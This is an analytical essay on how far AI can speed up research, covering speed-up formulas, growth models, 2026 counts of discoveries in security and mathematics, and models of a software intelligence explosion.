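An AI that does half the work of a project a hundred times faster only doubles the project's speed, and making the AI even faster adds almost nothing. If it does 90 per cent of the work at that speed, the project goes about nine times faster. An AI that does 99 per cent of the work ten times faster gives the same speed-up. Speed matters more when AI is still slow. If AI does 90 per cent of the work at twice human speed, doubling its speed helps more than giving it the remaining tenth. If finding a protein's shape takes a tenth of the time in a drug project, even an instant AlphaFold speeds up the project by only 11 per cent.

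Hebenstreit and colleagues consider a three-year biomedical project with 24 months of intellectual work and 12 months of laboratory work. If AI does the intellectual work a hundred times faster, the project takes about 12 months, a third of the original time. If robots also speed up the laboratory work 25 times, the project takes 3.6 months, including three months of waiting for biological processes that the robots don't shorten.

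They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers whether such speeds were plausible. Seven of the eight thought them too high for forming hypotheses and for carrying out experiments, and all seven who answered about designing experiments thought them too high there too. The researchers were more open to large gains in writing papers and getting ethics approval. The sample is tiny, but their doubts concern the parts of research where judgment matters most, and the formula shows how much depends on those parts.

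The formula can understate the speed-up from AI because a laboratory that no longer has to pay for one kind of work can spend the money on another. In Jones's model, machines account for a third of the research budget. If they become infinitely productive, the simple formula gives a speed-up of 1.5. Moving the freed third of the budget to the remaining work makes that work 1.5 times as fast too, which raises the total speed-up to 2.25. Real laboratories can't always hire so easily, so they may gain less.

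Even with flexible budgets, the share of research tasks that AI takes over matters more than how well it does them. Jones calculates that progress cannot become ten times as fast until AI takes over about half of the tasks that human researchers do now, however good the machines are. To reach that speed, machines would have to become roughly 100 times as productive as they are today if AI took over 60 per cent of the tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if it took over 80 per cent.

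The history of computing fits this. Jones says that a computer can finish in a minute a regression on a large data set that would take a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Another economist, Charles Jones, observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that we have 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. In both examples, the machines are extremely fast but do only a small share of the work, so the examples don't show what would happen if that share became large.

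A field can also increase its output by running more projects at once, even if each project takes as long as before. But if people still have to do a tenth of the work on each project and the number of people stays the same, they can complete at most ten times as many projects. This is the same limit that applies to finishing each project sooner.

How much of the work AI can do depends on the field. Oettl (2026) points out in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that new drugs and chips need physical testing, while almost every stage of software development happens on a computer. AI can write, test and revise a program thousands of times without any physical work. This makes software development and much of AI research among the easiest work for AI to speed up.

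### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that growth in AI labour could fit a hundred years of technological progress into ten. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that AI research effort, measured as the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution, grows about 25-fold a year. This combines a tenfold gain from models needing less compute to run at the same level of ability with a 2.5-fold gain from having more compute to run them on. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, which they think likely within two decades, the total grows almost as fast as AI's part of it.

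They then work out how much research a century in a decade would need, using a standard equation from the economics of growth:

(dA/dt)/A = α·S^λ·A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, allows for duplicated work. The exponent β, set at 2.4, determines how much harder progress gets as technology advances. Progress has to be ten times as fast as usual, which initially takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the usual effort. To maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40 per cent a year, or 29-fold over the decade. Together, these increases bring effort to about 620 times its original level.

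Even their conservative scenario goes far beyond that. In this scenario, developers can no longer enlarge their training runs, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or roughly ten-million-fold in a decade. By the same equation, that growth would bring more than 300 years of progress.

The 25-fold growth rate is shaky because it assumes that a tenfold gain in training efficiency makes models ten times cheaper to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in a footnote that theory suggests a gain of only about threefold, which would reduce total growth to about eightfold a year. But prices for a given level of performance have fallen at least as fast as they assume. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. All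 these rates are above the fivefold growth in the conservative scenario, so the argument still holds if the trends last.

The claim that AI effort grows 600 times as fast as human effort comes from dividing 2,400 per cent by 4 per cent. It is less impressive than it sounds, because AI effort grows about 80 times as fast when counted in doublings. The comparison also includes yearly improvements in hardware and software for AI but not for human researchers, who use computers too.

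### Whether AI labour can replace human labour

The argument depends most on treating more copies of an AI as more researchers. When AI first matches human effort, the two are equal by definition. After that, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that AI's contribution rises in line with the number of copies, though they acknowledge in a footnote that this is open to disagreement.

Suppose AI can do 80 per cent of the work of research and only people can do the rest. The first copies of the AI might be as useful as extra people, but even a billion copies could not make research more than 5 times as fast. Making a century of progress in a decade requires a speed-up of 10. By the simple formula, an AI a hundred times as fast as people would have to do about 91 per cent of the work to reach that. If money and people can move to the remaining tasks, as in Jones's model, the required share is lower,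 but AI must still do some minimum share.

MacAskill and Moorhouse account for the need for equipment and experiments. They multiply intellectual and physical inputs, each raised to a power, so enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other. Jones mainly uses a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to whatever is scarcest. If two equally important inputs both start at 1 and one grows without limit, output also grows without limit when the inputs are multiplied, but stays below 2 with a harmonic mean.

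The disagreement is largely about which kind of average describes research. Jones cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the typical result is close to the harmonic mean. Those estimates come from differences between people on research teams, so they may not apply to AI. They are still better evidence than either side's intuition, and they suggest that extra thinking can't fully make up for missing inputs.

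MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a more pessimistic case, in which research becomes harder to divide up as more researchers join, so the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of their number. Ten million times as much research effort would then make progress only about 13 times as fast. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear, especially once ideas also get harder to find.

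Their remaining defence is that progress can be uneven. Mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance so far that the average reaches a century's worth even if medicine does not advance at all. I would not call that a century of technology, because between 1925 and 2025 people gained antibiotics and jet aircraft as well as theorems. A related difficulty, which MacAskill and Moorhouse note, is that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive, so its later advances count for less.

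They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their case is strong if AI can do practically all intellectual work, the strict definition of AGI, but much weaker if it can do only most of that work, no matter how many copies are running.

### Ideas get harder to find

The number of researchers has already grown enormously without making progress faster. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The 2017 version defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. For chips, it fell by about 6.8 per cent a year. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, so growth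 has slowed.

Part of this fall comes from how they measure ideas. They treat a constant percentage improvement as a constant flow of ideas, although a doubling today adds far more transistors to a chip than a doubling did in 1970. They admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their measure is the right one for judging a takeoff, which needs growth at least as fast as exponential.

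Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, reply that artificial researchers are much easier to add than human ones. A developer could run about 20 times as many within hours by taking compute from other uses, or within weeks by installing more chips. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many at the original cost after little more than a year.

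This is a good answer for the part of research that consists of thinking. When productivity falls by 6.8 per cent a year, each two-year doubling of chip density takes about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. A tenfold increase in researchers would therefore sustain about sixteen more doublings at the old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse already account for this, since their β of 2.4 comes from Bloom and colleagues. But chip research also needs factories and experiments, which can't be copied like software.

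EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds that new ideas face barriers to implementation. This objection concerns the economy more than discovery, because ideas that nobody uses are still new knowledge, even if they don't make anyone richer.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could become much better at AI research without becoming much better at research in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, separates narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones are necessary for AI to speed up its own development.

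AI algorithms might improve faster because a computer can often check quickly whether a new one saves compute. It may take years to find out whether a business plan or a medical treatment works, and there may be too little data to train on. Suppose AI algorithms start to improve twice as fast, but each improvement adds only half as much as before to what AI can do in other fields. Progress in those fields then continues at its old rate, and people outside the AI companies might hardly notice the acceleration.

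The same problem can arise in AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times as efficient cuts total compute by just under half, as in the speed-up formula when AI does half the work. Some programs also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "growth spurts" are likely, in which AI progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't improve slow it down.

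There is no sharp line between a narrow speedup and a broad one. Mathematics and much of programming are also easy to check, so they could speed up along with AI research, and some of the gains may eventually spread to other work. But in METR's November tests, models were weaker on work that needs judgment, which suggests that the gains don't spread automatically. A sudden increase in new theorems would therefore be only weak evidence that AI was about to speed up medicine.

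## Whether discovery has sped up so far

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that language models had memorised almost every known fact but had made no new discoveries that he knew of. They have since made hundreds, mostly in mathematics. People would have made some of these discoveries anyway, so to show that discovery has sped up, we need counts that start before AI contributed anything.

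### Looking for a change of slope

In August, for METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, Cunningham and Rush (2026) plotted every public series of discovery counts they could find. They looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when they thought the effects of AI might become visible. They counted all discoveries, whether or not AI had helped, which avoids arguments over credit and includes discoveries by people who work faster because of AI. But anything else that changed in early 2026 would also affect the slope. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

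The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The last column of this table converts the 2026 counts to a yearly rate:

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
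| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI found at least 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL. Only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 flaws show any sign that AI helped find them. But Microsoft has told customers to expect more security updates because AI is helping to find flaws, so the credits for finding them probably understate AI's role.

The extra flaws are not all trivial. In cURL, the number rated above "low" severity rose from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. But attackers have not used most of them. The security company VulnCheck counted 45 per cent more disclosed vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more that attackers were known to have exploited. That gap may narrow, since attackers sometimes take months or years to exploit a flaw. The rise in discoveries could also be temporary, because old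 code contains a limited number of flaws and each fix removes one.

Mathematics seemed to have sped up too, but less clearly. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers on the preprint site arXiv in July 2026, about twice as many as in January, but a paper is not necessarily a discovery. A better test is how quickly people solve problems from lists drawn up in advance. Across five such lists, Cunningham and Rush found three problems that AI had helped solve in 2026, one of them only in part. The best known was the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about which polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude Fable found a counterexample.

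Too few problems on the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems have been solved recently to establish a trend. From 2019 to 2025, mathematicians solved just under two of them a year. By August 2026, mathematicians and AI had solved two more and half of another. Even if the half is counted as a whole, three or more solutions in eight months would happen by chance about one time in eight at the old rate. Solutions to the hundreds of problems left by Paul Erdős rose more visibly, but the pace had already picked up in 2024, for reasons Cunningham and Rush could not explain, and the dates of the solutions are unreliable.

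They found no clear acceleration in seven records of optimisation, where people try to make some procedure faster or better. Some of these records were unlikely to show one. The prize for compressing a fixed copy of Wikipedia had no new winner after October 2023, and Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, is released once a year and had no 2026 version yet. The chess program Stockfish is a much better test, because a third party plays 20,000 games between every new version and the same opponent on the same machine. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and that rate did not change in 2026. Its developers credit a language model with only one improvement, which made the program 0.6 per cent faster.

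Two of the seven records come from AI research. In the nanoGPT contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. AI had contributed five improvements, which together made up a small share of the progress. In a similar contest for image recognition, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent, which was not unusual compared with earlier records.

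### What autumn 2026 changed

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that a smooth flow in an idealised fluid can develop a singularity, in the strict sense of the word, in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it the most important proof by an AI model so far, by a significant margin. OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

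About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI's researchers gave them some help by carrying ideas from one team of agents to another, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). The agents used a great deal of compute, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figures, which put the agents' output for this problem at about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words). That would cost $6.5 million at the public price he gives for GPT-6 Astra.

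The results that followed in October took much less compute. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, which it had sorted into 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI puts the average compute for a result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each success took about 32 hours in total, which is still very little for a research result. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error.

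Then, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, determines how closely the prime numbers follow their average pattern. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records four separate machine checks, none of which found an error. Unlike OpenAI's October results, the proof took months of repeated work with an expert guiding the model, according to press coverage that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

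Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open question since the late 1970s. The question concerns two values calculated from a square table of numbers. The determinant is a sum of products, some with plus signs and some with minus signs, and there are shortcuts for calculating it. The permanent is the same sum with only plus signs. The proofs show that it has no such shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

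### The matrix-multiplication exponent

The clearest reversal was in one of METR's seven optimisation records, which concerns multiplying two tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The school method takes n³ multiplications. Cleverer methods need fewer operations for large n, and the best possible method would need about n^ω. The lowest proven upper bound on ω fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990 and then almost stopped falling. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. In August, Cunningham and Rush noted that people had made all of these advances and that there was no sign of acceleration.

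In October OpenAI's model lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, which was about fifty times as much progress as those six improvements together. Doubling n now multiplies the work by 4.76 instead of 5.17. In November a second proof showed that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains how that proof works. The proof assumes that a better method exists and uses it to shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating this would eventually make the networks smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the better method can't exist.

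Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. The new exponent won't make computers faster in practice, because it describes how the work grows for extremely large tables and doesn't provide a faster program for ordinary ones. It also can't fall any further, so no new records are possible. An acceleration can be real and very large but last only two months.

### Which of METR's findings still hold

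METR's finding that mathematics had sped up "somewhat" now understates the change. Six Millennium problems were open in August, and four at the end of November. Mathematicians had solved one in the 26 years before 2026. At that rate, two would be solved in the same year by chance less than once in a thousand years.

Announcement dates can make progress look more sudden than it was. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on one day, but its model took longer than a day to produce them. The company started work on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems, so competition explains part of the timing. The 4,000 problems in the October trial also included easier ones that the model has now solved, so fewer of those remain. Either a single jump in what AI can prove or the start of a continuing acceleration would produce a year like 2026.

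The most extreme forecast has already failed. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted at least a million newly solved problems by the end of the year, and answers to about 99 per cent of current questions. OpenAI's model solved or advanced about 9 per cent of the problems it tried.

The finding about optimisation still mostly holds. The matrix exponent record is a theorem about all possible methods, so it arguably should have been counted as mathematics from the start. The other six records concern programs that people run, and the new proofs don't change them. Vulnerability discovery was the strongest case for acceleration in August, and the autumn's mathematical results don't weaken it.

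### The rest of science

Most sciences have no equivalent of a list of open problems. Biologists and chemists judge one another's work by its quality, which nobody can add up into a score, so researchers have had to look for other signs of faster progress.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. If they work 45 hours a week and spend all the saved time on more research, they would get about 18 per cent more done. That is a large gain for a new tool but far from explosive, and people can easily misjudge how much time they save.

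The survey also found that time saved in one part of research doesn't necessarily produce more finished research. About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. AI seems to speed up coming up with ideas more than testing them. The speed-up formula in the last section predicts this when AI does the thinking and people still run the experiments.

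Published papers showed even less change, at least until early 2026. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, the economist James Brand (2026) used about twenty years of arXiv records and the full text of some 70,000 papers. The number of papers a year in arXiv's AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other fields had grown only slightly faster than before. The number of figures, tables and theorems per paper, a rough indicator of how many results each one reports, had not risen. Researchers who had posted papers before 2020 were appearing on more papers each year, but this was because teams had grown. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per person was nearly flat.

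Brand also had AI models check 4,800 proofs for mistakes. Mistakes seem to have become slightly more common in 2025, including simple algebra errors that a model could easily have caught. They should have become rarer if mathematicians had been using AI to check their work before posting it. Brand suspects that many researchers were not yet using the tools, and that those who were had too little time to read everything the models produced.

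This analysis appeared in June, before the best results of 2026, and many of its measurements stop at 2025. The doubling in combinatorics papers during 2026 suggests that a similar study now would find more growth, at least in mathematics. But Brand points to a problem that better models may not solve. A study of software production found that AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but the number of finished releases far less.

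Evidence from laboratories is thinner. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 beginners in a real laboratory. Access to AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models' extensive knowledge of biology did not automatically make people better at the physical work. The trial used mid-2025 models and measured beginners doing known procedures, so it doesn't show how much today's models help experienced biologists make discoveries.

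### Why some fields sped up and others didn't

The most popular explanation is that results are easy to check. This makes reinforcement learning easier, and it also means a trained model can produce many attempted proofs and use Lean, a proof checker, to reject the bad ones. Security researchers can similarly run an attack to see whether it works.

Easy checking explains why mathematics and security sped up before medicine. But progress on Stockfish and nanoGPT hasn't risen as fast, even though Stockfish's developers can test any change automatically by playing thousands of games, and nanoGPT's only need to time a training run. Easy checking may be necessary for a fast rise at this stage, but these contests suggest that it isn't enough.

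Spending explains some of the difference. In April Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of model use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and no one has offered Stockfish anything similar. OpenAI spent millions on its Millennium effort, but the average October result was cheap, so money can't be the main reason for the rise in mathematics. Money hasn't been enough in the nanoGPT contest either. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek observed that people had used a large number of tokens on it with little result.

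Secrecy is a more plausible explanation for the lack of a visible speed-up in AI research than in other fields. A company that discovers how to train models more cheaply has good reason to keep the method secret. Google DeepMind has disclosed that its AlphaEvolve system made one important operation 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1 per cent, but other savings may never become public. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 will help with building frontier language models, so outsiders can't always use the best tools. Secrecy can't explain the lack of change in the chess program Stockfish, because anyone can contribute to it and AI companies have little to gain from hiding a better chess program.

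The remaining explanation is that some problems are harder for AI than others. Thousands of people have spent years making small improvements to chess programs, so there may be few left to find. But a long period without human progress is poor evidence of that, as the matrix exponent showed. Mathematics may suit AI better because much more has been written about it than about tuning chess programs. One number theorist said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

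None of the four explanations fits every field. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, someone has paid for many attempts, and useful ideas already exist but are scattered. Much of AI research meets these conditions, which is why people disagree about what the results in mathematics mean for it.

### Solving problems and understanding them

In September Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems but object that a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians have valued famous problems because solving one used to require new ideas, which others then simplified, taught and applied elsewhere. If companies mass-produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, the number of solved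 problems stops being a good measure of the understanding mathematicians wanted.

Written versions of the Riemann proof, for example, ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Alpöge. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been writing a guide to it with the help of three AI models. By 22 November the guide had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. Mathematicians know the hypothesis is true, but so far they have learned much less than they would have from a short human proof.

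Other results have been easier to understand. Within weeks of OpenAI's October proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, outside researchers had found a different proof of the bound and extended it to other number systems. By 27 October the computer scientist Amir Shpilka had published *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026), which also gives an explicit algorithm. So AI proofs can be readable, though the largest may take years to understand.

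Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will seem less convincing over time. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he replies that mathematicians have changed their idea of a proof before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages by many people, and no individual can fully absorb it. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Daniel Litt expects AI to surpass people soon at most or all of mathematics. He still shares some of the medallists' worry, because badly designed institutions could let human understanding stall even while AI improves.

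Human understanding matters less for a takeoff than for the mathematics profession, because an AI system can use a theorem proved in Lean as a step in another proof even if no person has read it. But the medallists' point does limit what we can conclude from counts of solved problems, since one new method adds more to later research than a thousand answers that lead to no further work.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, had made a related argument in August. Machines took over calculation and then algebra, and are now taking over proof, but Ord considers two other activities more important. One is choosing the right questions. More mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that proved a theorem every microsecond would make almost no progress by trying them all. The other is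 opening new fields, as Descartes did by uniting geometry with algebra. Ord points out that someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved or four-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for two thousand years.

Ord tries to quantify the value of a question by noting that a yes-or-no question contains all the information in the finished theorem except one bit, the answer. This measures the length of the statement, not the work of settling it. For example, the Riemann hypothesis contained nearly all of that information when it was posed in 1859, but settling it took 167 years.

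The argument about new fields is stronger. None of the celebrated results of 2026 opened a field comparable to probability or calculus. Ord says there is little evidence either way, because nobody has a good test of whether AI can ask important questions. Without such a test, developers also have no obvious way to train a model to ask them. Ord accepts that AI may learn both skills, perhaps quickly.

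### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

Patel replied to Ord in November with *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), which accepts that AI has been best at well-defined problems, such as finding counterexamples, and worse at inventing theories. But AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do what Ord considers most important. Patel thinks skill at well-defined problems will matter even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mostly want a training method that works, and they have made great progress with little theory.

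Patel's example is the transformer. Before its inventors published it, researchers already knew about attention, which it uses to relate words to one another. A friend of Patel's who works in AI thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a system that kept trying many combinations of known ideas might have found it. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

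The comparison is good for the search for ideas, and it implies a prediction that people can check publicly. If Patel is right, progress should have sped up in the nanoGPT and image-recognition contests, which are AI research with a clear goal and a quick test. It had not clearly done so by August. That doesn't refute Patel, since the matrix exponent was also flat in August and fell in October. But a similar sudden improvement in these contests would be much better evidence about AI research than a proof of another famous theorem.

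The contest problems are also easier to solve by search than the problems that matter most to AI companies. Lean can check a proof completely, however important the theorem is, but a small experiment can't always show how valuable a new training method will be. Much of the transformer's advantage appears only at large scale, so an AI that tested ten thousand ideas on small models might try the next transformer without recognising how much better it was than the rest.

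## When AI research done by AI would keep accelerating

Suppose an AI could do everything that human AI researchers do, including recognising the next transformer. Progress would almost certainly be faster for a while, but it might not keep getting faster. I. J. Good thought it would, and the argument for an intelligence explosion runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity.
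2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. Machine intelligence would therefore explode.

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left step 4 implicit. Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4. A machine with an ability of 100 might design one with 150, which designs one with 175, and so on, with each gain half as large as the one before. Every machine would be better than its designer, as step 4 requires, but none would ever reach 200. Even if the gains stayed the same size, each could take longer to find than the last, because the machines would find the easy ones first. To get from step 4 to step 5, Good needed the further premise that machines get better at finding improvements faster than improvements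 get harder to find.

### Research effort against harder ideas

The equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse used for technology in general also describes this contest. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software and R the research effort going into it, counted in researchers, human or artificial. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units,

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress 1.68 times as fast. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

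(dA/dt)/A = R^λ · A^(−β)

With a β of 1, a fixed team's growth rate halves each time the software doubles in efficiency.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to

A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is 1, the software improves exponentially. If r is below 1, progress slows down, even though every researcher is an AI and their number keeps growing.

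If β is 1 and r is 1.2, twice as many researchers make progress 2.3 times as fast, but ideas also become harder to find, which halves that speed. The growth rate therefore rises by 15 per cent with each doubling of software efficiency, and each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next three take 3.5, 3.0 and 2.6 months, and the curve diverges after about 31 months. If r is 0.8 instead, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.74 times as fast, which isn't enough to make up for the harder ideas. Each doubling then takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and after 31 months the software is about 46 times as efficient as at the start.

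An observer couldn't easily tell these two cases apart in the first year, because both would look like very fast progress. After 12 months the software would be about 12 times as efficient in the accelerating case and about 6 times as efficient in the slowing one.

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but not exactly how fast. If r is 1.2 and β is 1, then λ is 1.2, which requires researchers to help one another more than they duplicate one another's work. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is exactly 1 and r is still 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, and the curve diverges after about 37 months.

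Researchers can estimate r while people still do the work. If effort grows at a steady rate g_R and efficiency at a steady rate g_A, the growth equation balances only when λ·g_R = β·g_A, so

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

This makes r the number of times the software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Computer chips show why falling research productivity doesn't rule out an explosion. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, chip density doubled every two years while the research effort needed to sustain that pace grew by about 6.8 per cent a year, which gives an r of about 5. Ideas were getting much harder to find, but chip density still grew much faster than research effort. Progress in chips didn't explode, because people designed them and better chips didn't produce more people. For technology as a whole, the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse used (0.75 and 2.4) give an r of 0.31.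 So the chance of an explosion depends a lot on whether AI software is more like chips or more like the rest of technology.

### What the equation leaves out

In this model the AIs become cheaper to run but not more intelligent, so Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Developers could also use AI research to make the AIs more intelligent, and presumably would, so the model may understate what could happen.

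Ord's main objection is that the equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI has to find an improvement, and someone has to build it into the next AI before that AI can look for more. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough.

Suppose each generation takes three months and increases efficiency by the square of its current value. Starting from 1, efficiency goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and after 15 months it is over 3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but efficiency remains finite on every date. With the same starting value, the continuous equation dA/dt = A², where A is efficiency and t is counted in generations, reaches infinity after three months, when the step-by-step version has only doubled.

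Training a new model now takes months, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could ever get arbitrarily close to zero. If he is right, growth could not become infinite at a finite date, but its doubling time could keep getting shorter. Whether progress speeds up or fades would still depend on whether r exceeds 1.

### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected the evidence on r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They drew mostly on work by Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field to measure effort. Their central estimates were:

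| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of planning problem) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They gave the most weight to image recognition, where the range was 0.8 to 2.4. The last estimate, which is the roughest, comes from dividing the typical algorithm's improvement of 28 per cent a year by the growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

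Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgment. They thought r might be up to twice as high once they counted improvements made after a model's main training, and perhaps twice as high again once they counted new abilities as well as lower costs. Their best guess was then 1 to 4. But compute was growing throughout the period they drew on, and researchers may have needed it to find and test their ideas, so they lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where the number of chips stays fixed.

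The evidence therefore doesn't show whether r would be above 1. All but one of the estimates in the table are above 1, but nobody has measured the last adjustment, which takes the range back below 1. Eth and Davidson gave most weight to the image-recognition estimate, but it concerns the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of artificial researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Counting researchers also doesn't show whether their average ability has changed. Eth and Davidson admit that the equation itself may be wrong, since the evidence that AI research follows it is mostly indirect.

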